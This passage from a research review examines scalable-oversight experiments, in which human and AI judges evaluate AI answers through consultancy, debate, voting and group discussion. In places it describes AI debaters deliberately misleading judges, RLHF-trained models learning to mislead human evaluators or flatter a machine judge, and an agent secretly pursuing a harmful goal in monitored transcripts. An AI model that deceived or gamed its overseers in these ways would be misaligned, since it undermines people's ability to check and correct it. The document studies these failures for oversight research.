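Participants were right 55 per cent of the time at first and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

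The score of 71 per cent covers both questions the model had got wrong and questions it had got right. Each of the 192 participants had one question the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. To reach 71 per cent overall, participants must have answered about 82 per cent of the other 576 questions correctly. They therefore corrected 72 of the model's errors but changed about 100 of its right answers to wrong ones.

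Whether this sort of checking helps depends on how accurate the model is. These people corrected 37.5 per cent of the model's errors and changed 18 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, checking improves on any model that is right less than about 68 per cent of the time and makes a more accurate one worse. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, people with the same correction rate would have to spoil fewer than 2 per cent of its right answers to avoid lowering accuracy. This calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a pharmacist might gladly send back several sound programs to stop one dangerous one.

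The 72 corrections also overstate the participants' skill. In 20 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or conversations that yielded nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will not work on a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

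Reading arguments for both options did help participants on the questions the model had got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. These participants moved less towards the model's answer in general, which made their stated probabilities less accurate overall because the model was right three times out of four.

Recchia and colleagues also looked for ways to predict who would judge well. Scores on a numeracy test and a test of logical deduction were weakly related to accuracy (correlations of 0.25 and 0.15), while scores on a set of trick questions and a long logic puzzle were unrelated to it. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no difference. Each person had only four questions, so the experiment could hardly have identified good judges and is weak evidence against selecting them by test.

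People helped by an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually beat either alone. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight addresses, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Twenty minutes of research

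Prolific participants had spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues wanted people with more time and commitment, so they chose 106 British freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork who had already completed a small version of the task, and paid them $17.50 a question. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks on the same subjects as before (two branches of law, surgery and translation into Lojban). For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4's answers were right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For a translation that depended on two Lojban verbs, for example, the suggestions included finding the exact meaning of each.

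The freelancers with suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without were right 74 per cent. The suggestions may just have been poor. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39 per cent would steer a layperson towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 per cent.

More worryingly, people's confidence rose when they saw the model's answer and rose again after they had researched it, even when the answer was wrong. A later group, who earned an extra $15 for almost every right answer, showed the same pattern. In their written explanations, several said they had become surer of the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, who could not work out a legal question at all, went with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct".

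Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Someone who looks for a mistake in a single answer and doesn't find one should become a little more confident in it. But if people weigh what they find correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers should fall, because the contradictions they discover in some will outweigh the reassurance they get from the rest. Here the average rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding no mistake, though the twelve wrong answers may have been unusually misleading. The participants' research still had some value, since their confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

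The freelancers' scores also suggest that they deferred to GPT-4. Anyone who copied it every time would have scored 75 per cent, and the scores of those without suggestions clustered around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or about two questions. Ten people did the task with a search engine and no AI. Their average was similar, at 73 per cent, but the standard deviation was 12 points. Two scored 50 and 58 per cent, while two others scored 88 and 90, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers.

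If a fifth of the freelancers could have reached such scores alone, about twenty of the 106 should have reached them with the model's answer in front of them, but none did. Perhaps seeing the answer first helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. Ten people recruited outside the randomised trial cannot settle this, but the possibility would be cheap to test and is a reason to ask judges to form their own view before they see the model's. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that people and AI systems do better together in that order.

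Professional experience made no detectable difference to accuracy. Of the 116 people in the study, including the ten without AI, 16 had worked or trained in medicine and 10 in law. The analysis used their accuracy across all four subjects, so the surgery and Lojban questions would have diluted any advantage lawyers had on the legal questions. The result is therefore very weak evidence about how well experts judge within their own field.

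### Models trained to win approval

None of these participants faced a model trained to persuade them. Bowman's assistant was trained with RLHF for general helpfulness, not on these participants' verdicts. Recchia's was an ordinary chatbot giving its own answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that open consultancy was originally a tougher test, because in the version Roger proposed in 2024, the developer trains the AI on how strongly its justifications convince the judge.

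Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how RLHF affects human judges. They used it to train models on QuALITY's reading questions and on programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training raised the share of answers that people approved, but not the share that were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

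That result has not held up well. A review of the study's code, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, traced much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When the reviewers fixed and reran one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute that training on approval rewards misleading answers, and the models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did learn to flatter and deceive a machine judge. But it is still unknown how much ordinary RLHF raises the error rate of human judges, or whether experts would resist this effect better than laypeople.

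### When the expert layer disappears

Recchia's ten unaided researchers answered 73 per cent of two-option questions correctly with only a search engine. A search engine is much less useful on harder questions. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, people with doctoral-level knowledge of the subject were right 65 per cent of the time, while skilled non-experts with web access were right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

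The non-experts were specialists in other fields, so differences in intelligence or general education do not explain the 31-point gap. Very little of their skill at research and reasoning carried over to a subject they did not know. This is the clearest evidence in this line of work for choosing domain experts when a judge has to work out the answer without help, but it does not show that non-experts would do as badly at judging between two good arguments. The experts were also far from perfect, scoring 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight, according to the benchmark tracker labindex.

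Models have since overtaken both groups. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and most non-experts got wrong. Experts scored 81.3 per cent on it, according to labindex. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the best result in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), at 95.45 per cent, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because so little is left to measure. These questions would have suited Cotra's sandwich well when she described it, but the individual expert now belongs in the lower layer.

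Cotra foresaw this and was fairly optimistic. She argued that if a method works in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when the model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Recchia's reanalysis suggests that a method may have worked only because the people using it knew things the model did not, which would be hard to notice until they lost that advantage. Cotra's argument is safer for methods that have already helped people who knew nothing the model didn't, and neither the chats nor the research suggestions in Recchia's studies passed that test.

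Researchers can still build a sandwich by making the lower layer weaker. Another commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts, as Bowman's five-minute limit did. The answer key then comes from people who had the time or the facts, and they need not be cleverer than the model. But lacking time is different from lacking expertise. Someone who has not read the story can recognise the right passage as soon as the model quotes it, whereas a layperson may not recognise the decisive line of a proof even when looking at it.

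Participants in these experiments also had little chance to become good judges. Recchia's Prolific participants had a tutorial that took a median of 18 minutes. Bowman's saw the correct answer after each of 100 questions, and their accuracy with the model improved by an average of 0.7 per cent between the first half and the second. Practice may do little, or a hundred unrelated questions may be a bad way to learn. Training the workers, as Cotra suggests, would require something closer to a course, with exercises on spotting the errors a particular model makes and a final test on errors it has not made before.

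## Debate experiments: how much the individual judge matters

Researchers who run debate experiments have prepared their judges more thoroughly. Some recruited competitive debaters, and others had online workers practice for weeks and dropped the weaker ones.

### Better judges, same failures

The earliest of these experiments, at OpenAI in 2019, used people as debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) say they first planned to show finished debates to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They worried that even able workers would rush, so they switched to better judges who could also question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

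The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). In a similar debate about an iceberg, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the honest debater denied that the displacement increases, and the ice and air together if the honest debater denied that the water would spill. A judge new to the subject could easily miss this change of meaning, and the honest debater had only a few hundred characters to explain it.

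Barnes and colleagues decided that the rules were at fault and stopped looking for better judges. They made each round narrow the dispute to one contested claim. They also let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later exchanges, so that the opponent could not change a definition when it was convenient. They told judges to assume that one of the debaters never lies, so a judge who catches a lie can decide the debate without weighing the two cases as a whole. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes.

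Better judges did not solve the problem, although the team had good reason to want them to. This was not, however, a controlled comparison of two groups of judges.

Short debates also had disappointing results on an easier task. In two 2022 experiments, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns on QuALITY, the reading questions that Bowman's participants had answered. The judges also had 90 seconds to read the story, and the debates did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. They add that debaters have less reason to be careful when they expect little or no cross-questioning.

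### Judges who had not read the story

Michael and colleagues therefore withheld the story from their judges. The judges saw a question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters chose to quote, which averaged 3.5 per cent of the text. Software marked the genuine quotations. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew.

Nineteen people took turns as debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges learned the right answer after each debate, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Judges were right in 84 per cent of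 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, which also used human advisers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and the student judges with online workers. They hired thirty people at $35 an hour through Pareto, a platform that recruits by referral, and asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. In the first week, each worker judged 24 fairly easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 harder questions about stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped nine workers, and the other 21 played a game that teaches people to state their confidence accurately. Those 21 had also made more than a hundred judgements each, on average, in trial runs before the main test.

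In the main test, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated 47 questions, each presenting the most persuasive of sixteen drafts. Judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. GPT-4 Turbo was right 76 per cent of the time when it judged debates on the same questions.

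### Whose mistakes they were

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts in the main test to find out what caused them. Judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies.

In 67 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages, often missing one that would have settled the matter. In 26 per cent, the honest debater had not properly answered the opponent. An inattentive judge contributed to 25 per cent, and the judge's false intuitions, bad logic and accidental clicks contributed to another 11 per cent between them. A verdict could have several causes, so at most 36 per cent of the wrong verdicts, or about four in every hundred debates, involved a slip by the judge. Judges who never slipped would therefore have been right in at most about 92 per cent of the debates, compared with the actual 88 per cent.

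Consultancies failed differently. In 74 per cent of the failures, the judge did not get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. This is hard because honest and dishonest consultants will both say that nothing in the story counts against their answer. Michael's judges learned to ask for passages by line number, sometimes at random, from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. They also presented the opposite account to see what evidence the consultant would produce against it. A judge needs these techniques less in a debate, because the opponent already has a reason to look for that evidence.

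When the debaters were people, judges were responsible for more of the errors. Michael and colleagues' judges got about 24 debates wrong. They had missed a clear argument in 38 per cent of these and followed a false intuition in 29 per cent, while the honest debater had neglected important evidence in 46 per cent. In a third of the 24, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reason. If another round had corrected all of these, accuracy would have risen from 84 to about 90 per cent. Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds, partly because judges can stop too soon. Such a rule costs little and works with any judge, so it makes sense to try it before paying for more patient judges.

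### How far judges differ

Michael's two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Some of this is luck, because the average judge had only eight debates, and someone who is right 84 per cent of the time will get all eight right about a quarter of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for 36 out of 36, but that record is less impressive because the two judges were picked out after their scores were known.

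Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives a better idea of how much judges differ, because it separates differences in skill from chance. The model uses log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the same scale as the voting weights for judges of unequal skill. In human debates, the average judge scores 1.8 and the variance between judges is 0.2. A judge one standard deviation above the average would therefore be right about 90 per cent of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below it about 79 per cent. For human consultancies, the same calculation gives 86 and 60 per cent. Judges therefore differed more in consultancies, where they had to question a single adviser, than in debates.

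Khan and colleagues also found that accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies, mainly because some judges were much easier for a dishonest consultant to fool than others. But chance explains part of the difference. Each judge had about 23 debates and 23 consultancies, so even if all the judges had been equally good, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 7 points in debates and 9 in consultancies.

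The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a developer could gain by choosing judges carefully. If a developer could identify the best tenth of people like Michael's judges without error, those judges would be right about 93 per cent of the time in debates, 7 points more than the average judge, and about 91 per cent of the time in consultancies, 16 points more than average. These estimates rest on a few dozen mistakes by judges and could easily be several points out, but selection appears to help most in consultancies, where the judge hears from no opposing debater.

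If Khan's workers varied as much as Michael's judges, dropping the nine least accurate out of thirty would have raised accuracy in debates by only 2 or 3 points. Real filters are less exact, so the actual gain was probably smaller. Most of the 88 per cent accuracy must have come from something other than filtering.

Khan and colleagues chose the nine workers without an answer key, as Irving and Askell had hoped would be possible. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other workers, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor. Afterwards, they found that ranking the workers by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But this method works only if most judges are right about most questions. When most of them share a mistake, filtering by agreement removes the people who did not make it. Dooskin's A/B testers would easily have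 passed a test of agreement, although they were right only about half the time.

In one comparison, Khan and colleagues varied only the judge, giving identical debates to several language models. The more capable models were more accurate, whether the debaters were strong or weak. In consultancies, the more capable models had very little advantage, perhaps because another model had already asked all the questions, so a better judge couldn't ask better ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the AI judge was above a certain level of ability, which fits the threshold that Irving and colleagues proposed. Neither result measures how much human judges of different ability would differ on the same debates.

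### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges who already had opinions on the subject, so they chose Covid-19 rather than the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and selected 68. Half of them accepted the mainstream scientific view, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

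The judges had to say whether claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread" were true. They gave an initial answer, read three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, with a chance to ask questions, and then answered again. GPT-4o could cite articles and websites, but the judges had only its account of the contents.

| Percentage of verdicts correct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
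| Mainstream judges, debate | 64 | 71 |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62 | 69 |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63 | 56 |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | 59 | 64 |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptics were 5 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, a difference small enough to be chance.

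The reason seems to be that mainstream judges were easier to talk out of a right answer. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept it 40 per cent of the time and sceptics 61 per cent. The two groups were about equally ready to give up a wrong answer when the consultant was right. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a fluent chatbot. That distrust would be useful in a judge, even if the beliefs that come with it are not. But these figures come from only 140 sessions, and people with other reasons for scepticism might behave differently.

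The comparison between debate and consultancy has a more serious weakness. All 68 people did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected, which may explain some of debate's 10-point overall advantage. The change from before a debate to after it is safer evidence because it compares each judge with themselves.

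Rahman and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with GPT-4o. They gave it each judge's age, education, politics and Covid beliefs and told it to judge as that person would. After debates, these simulated judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, and 77.3 per cent when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8 per cent.

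This does not mean that GPT-4o had learned to imitate the judges. With a persona, it gave the same verdict as the corresponding person 66 per cent of the time, slightly less often than without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5 and 70.1 per cent would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their errors were independent. It is unclear why a persona should make the model more accurate. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the answers in training, because the claims come from a public dataset. Michael and colleagues had warned that AI judges may decide from memory and pay little attention to the debate.

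People can also be swayed on subjects they have no opinion about. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 Prolific participants each judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. Changes in presentation alone moved their verdicts by about 9 points.

### Practice, and whether skill carries over

None of these experiments shows how much practice helps. Michael's judges received feedback after every debate, while Khan's received none after their first week because the researchers did not want them to keep learning during the experiment. Both groups did well, but neither study included untrained judges who read the same debates, so neither can isolate the effect of training.

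Training may have affected how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. Khan's judges, who had played the calibration game, were if anything underconfident in debates. They gave 65 per cent of their verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those were right. Michael's judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. After human debates, the verdicts they gave with at least 95 per cent confidence were right 88 per cent of the time. Rahman's judges, who had no such training, did worse. After consultancies, their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.335. Lower is better, and answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25.

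The method of training also seems to matter. Before switching to the game, Khan and colleagues tried to teach calibration with a points system that rewarded honest statements of confidence. Many workers misunderstood it and thought they would score highest by always claiming maximum confidence.

For overseeing AI, it matters more whether a good judge of one subject is also a good judge of another. Khan's workers trained on magazine articles and then judged science-fiction stories, which is a small change of subject. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how a team at New York University tried a much larger one. The team hired five people who had worked on Khan's experiments and could not program. It showed them a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and two language models argued about which output the code would produce. The judges could also use a search engine.

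The pharmacist would be in much the same position.

The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then gave up. On easy questions, the models defended the wrong answer so badly that judges saw through them even in consultancies. On harder questions, the models made so many mistakes on both sides that the right answer had no competent advocate. The team did not regard this as evidence against debate, because it had set out to study advisers who could exploit a layperson's ignorance and had not produced any.

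The pilots could not have shown much about the judges either, because even a score of eight out of ten would have been compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The team noticed that the judges hardly used the search engine, visiting less than one website per session on average. One reader suggested that a judge could ask both models what to look up.

Language models now argue and program far better than they did then, so the experiment would be worth repeating. Khan's workers already have a long record of judging debates about stories. If each of them also judged a few dozen debates about code, researchers could see whether the people who judged stories best also judged code best. This is Irving and Askell's third question, and debates about stories alone cannot answer it.

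### Subject knowledge

The experiments so far look like this when set side by side.

| Experiment | Judges | Preparation | What the judges lacked | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Able, motivated people | – | An understanding of the physics | Not reliably | – |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters | Feedback after every debate | The story | 84% | 74% |
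| Khan and colleagues | 21 online workers, chosen from 30 | Two weeks of practice and selection, then trial runs | The story | 88% | 78% |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | 5 non-programmers | Earlier work on story debates | Any knowledge of programming | Too few to tell | Too few to tell |
| Rahman and colleagues | Online workers with firm views on Covid: 68 in consultancies, 51 in debates | Consultancies before the debates | The sources cited | 70% | 60% |

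The slightly higher accuracy of online workers with two weeks' training may not mean that they judge better than student debaters, because the two studies filtered their questions differently and used different debaters. Judges' accuracy depends a good deal on the debaters. In Khan's trial runs and main test, accuracy after debates between GPT-4 models ranged from 86 to 92 per cent. When the same pool of judges read debates between weaker models, they did worse than in any of those rounds. Michael's judges were right 78 per cent of the time when GPT-4 debated and 84 per cent when humans did, although that difference could be due to chance.

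The most important column for choosing an overseer is what the judges lacked. In the story experiments, being an expert meant having read the story, and a debater could pass on the relevant part of that expertise in a quotation. Khan's judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, almost matching people who have read the stories, who get at least 89 per cent of such questions right. The quotations were essential to this. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, and they were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. The researchers point out that without quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out.

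The physics debates offered the judge nothing comparable. A quotation from a textbook does not help someone who cannot tell whether "displacement" has changed its meaning between two sentences. The pharmacist can run the program on a particular prescription, which is as good as a quotation because she knows what the answer should be. An argument about whether the program will fail when two nurses use it at once is more like the iceberg debate. These experiments support using lay judges when they can check the evidence themselves, but give little reason to trust them with arguments they cannot check.

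The experiments in the table do not show whether experts would do better, because none of them gave the same debates to experts and laypeople. Rahman's comparison comes closest, but it was between sceptics and people whose general beliefs were nearer to the science, who need not have anything like a virologist's expertise. Those people began only slightly ahead of the sceptics on particular claims, by 2 points before the debates and 4 before the consultancies.

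A direct test would be hard to design. Physicists given the iceberg debate would solve the puzzle themselves and ignore the debaters, so their high scores would show only that they know physics. The test would need questions that even the experts could not answer alone, but whose answers the experimenters knew. For example, specialists could judge debates about recent results in their own field that they had not yet seen, while laypeople and trained judges judged the same debates.

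## Experiments with panels: voting against discussion

The judges in these debates all decided alone. A developer who can afford several judges per question must choose whether to count their votes straight away or let them talk first. Mercier and Claidière, in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, explain that discussion reduces the independence and diversity that voting and averaging rely on, but that people also tend to give better answers after talking in small groups.

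### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues studied both options with human judges and AI debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. One true statement is that in 2022 the Frontier supercomputer became the first public exascale machine, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The false statement paired with it is that Frontier was the first petascale machine, which would make it a thousand times slower. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement.

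The researchers recruited non-experts through Prolific and kept 507 after removing people who rushed or failed an attention check. Each person first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that exascale computers exist or that they do not, and then judged one debate or consultancy. About half of the sample held a false general belief, and these people usually got the specific statement wrong too, so accuracy started low by design.

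| Procedure | What is counted | Right before (%) | Right after debate or consultancy (%) | Right after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judge | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate, single judge | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
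| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 105 people | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Among single judges, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one after a debate, and 4 moved the other way. Debate therefore corrected 35 per cent of the judges who were wrong and misled 11 per cent of those who were right. Consultancy corrected 41 per cent and misled 44 per cent, and its judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate's advantage was that it misled a smaller share of the people who already had the right answer.

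Given those rates, the size of the gain also depends on the low starting point. If they held for other judges, debate would stop helping once about 77 per cent of judges were right at the outset, and a group that began at 63 per cent would gain about 6 points. Rahman and colleagues' judges began at about that level and gained 7 points.

A final score of 57.6 per cent is still poor. Ninety-two people guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which is also compatible with guessing.

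### Counting three votes

Carro and colleagues simulated voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. These people had read it either in the single-judge experiment or before one of the discussions. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the totals were 33 and 47. With three voters, weighting changes the result only if one dissenter is more confident than the other two combined.

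A majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the voters have, so the 19-point gain from voting does not show that debate helped groups more than single judges, who gained 16 points. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 48 per cent of people were right before the debate and 59 per cent after it. Three independent voters with those accuracies would produce a correct majority 48 and 63 per cent of the time, so a gain of about 10 points for individuals would become about 15 for groups. The actual groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time after the debate, almost exactly as calculated. On these figures, tripling the number of judges raises accuracy by about 4 points.

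The members' initial beliefs mattered far more than how their votes were counted. After the debate, groups were right 83 per cent of the time if most members had started with the true general belief, and 42 per cent of the time if most had started with the false one. A developer with a question nobody can answer would not know which kind of group it had hired.

### Talking after the debate

In the human discussions, two to four people met in an online chatroom for three to ten minutes while a researcher posted neutral prompts. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, but average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

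In the mixed discussions, each person talked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 without being told what they were. One model argued for each statement, so the conversation resembled a second debate. Nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These results give no reason to add a discussion once judges have read a debate, but they do not establish that voting is better. The vote was right in 62.5 per cent of groups, and 62.2 per cent of people were right after discussion. With only 72 groups, the first figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Carro and colleagues also mostly compared each procedure with its own starting point, not with the other procedures. A fair comparison would randomly assign panels to vote with or without discussion and score the panel's verdict in both cases.

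### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept than for weighting votes. In a pool of verdicts from the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3 per cent were right. Among those with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74 per cent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 per cent and kept 27.6 per cent of the verdicts.

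Out of 100 verdicts, a developer using the stricter threshold would therefore accept about 28, of which 21 would be right. Someone else would have to decide the other 72, on which the judges would have been right about 56 per cent of the time. Using the threshold raises accuracy more than voting did and needs only one judge per question, but a quarter of the accepted verdicts are still wrong. Khan's judges, who had practised stating their confidence, were far more reliable when they felt this sure. They also had quotations to rely on, so practice may explain only part of the difference.

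### Conformity among AI judges

Carro and colleagues also built panels of AI judges and told each one to hold a true or a false general belief. The judges read a debate, answered, and then exchanged arguments over three rounds. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed sides 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, these rates were 54 and 5 per cent.

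Requiring panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels deadlocked, which could account for most of the net loss of 19 correct panels. A developer might welcome a deadlock, because it marks a case that needs a closer look.

Conformity would do little harm if judges with the right answer were less likely to give it up than judges with the wrong one. Among copies of one model, lone judges gave up a right answer 26 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 18 per cent of the time, though that gap could be chance. In seven-member panels of different models with different personas, the pattern clearly reversed, with lone judges giving up a right answer 11 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 28 per cent of the time. These were also the panels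 in which discussion raised accuracy.

That improvement is hard to interpret because it reflects how many individual judges were right. If judges in the minority join a majority that is already right, more judges are right but the panel's verdict stays the same. Carro and colleagues did not have the diverse panels vote, so we don't know whether voting would have worked as well for them as discussion. Panel size again made little difference. After discussion, judges in diverse panels of three were only about one point less accurate than those in panels of seven.

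### When talking helps

Other experiments have found large benefits from discussion. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) asked 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. People first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. When 100 students repeated the experiment in a laboratory, the average of four groups was again more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium.

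But one group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than that of ten people's first answers. The benefit appeared when Navajas and colleagues averaged three or more groups. Discussion made answers more similar within each group and more different between groups, so the groups' errors partly cancelled when averaged. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Carro and colleagues scored what people believed after discussion in a single group and never combined several groups.

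A single group can sometimes gain from talking too. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment with 125 groups of four in online chatrooms. The groups' agreed answers had about 39 per cent less error than the averages of their members' first answers. The chat logs suggest that it helped to break the problem into parts, which some groups did while others just pooled their guesses. A group might reason that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with storeys of 3.5 metres, which gives 350 metres, 26 too many. Groups that did more of this made smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (0.20). A further experiment with 240 people gave stronger evidence, because groups told to break problems down did better than groups told to combine their guesses.

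This method was of little use to Carro's participants. They had to choose between two statements, so they could not compromise on a figure in between, and most of the statements contained no quantity to break down. They had also just read the same six arguments, so they had little to tell one another. In Buenos Aires, people first heard each other's reasons in the conversation, and each member of a group might remember something different about the Eiffel Tower.

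Splitting people into groups also affects votes differently from averages. If equal groups each average their members' estimates, the average of the groups equals the average of everyone, so the split makes no difference. But suppose nine independent judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, vote on a yes-or-no question. Their majority is right 73.3 per cent of the time. If they split into three rooms of three, each room votes and the majority of rooms decides, the figure falls to 71.6 per cent. Discussion would have to raise each room's accuracy slightly, from 64.8 to about 66.1 per cent, to make up the loss, but the human discussions after Carro's debates produced no improvement.

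This suggests the hospital should use different methods for different questions. To estimate how many false alarms her program will raise in a week, the pharmacist could have nurses discuss the question in several small groups and average the groups' answers. To decide whether the program is safe to install, she should at least collect everyone's vote before they talk.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tried the Buenos Aires procedure on three small language models from different companies. In one task, the models read 50 transcripts of an AI agent and rated how suspicious its behaviour was from 0 to 10. The agent had secretly pursued a harmful goal in 25 of the transcripts. On those 25, the rating the models agreed on after discussion was more accurate than the average of their first ratings, and on average they gave none of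 the harmless transcripts a high score. Discussion also helped them estimate the number of disks in a jar, judge conference papers and forecast football results.

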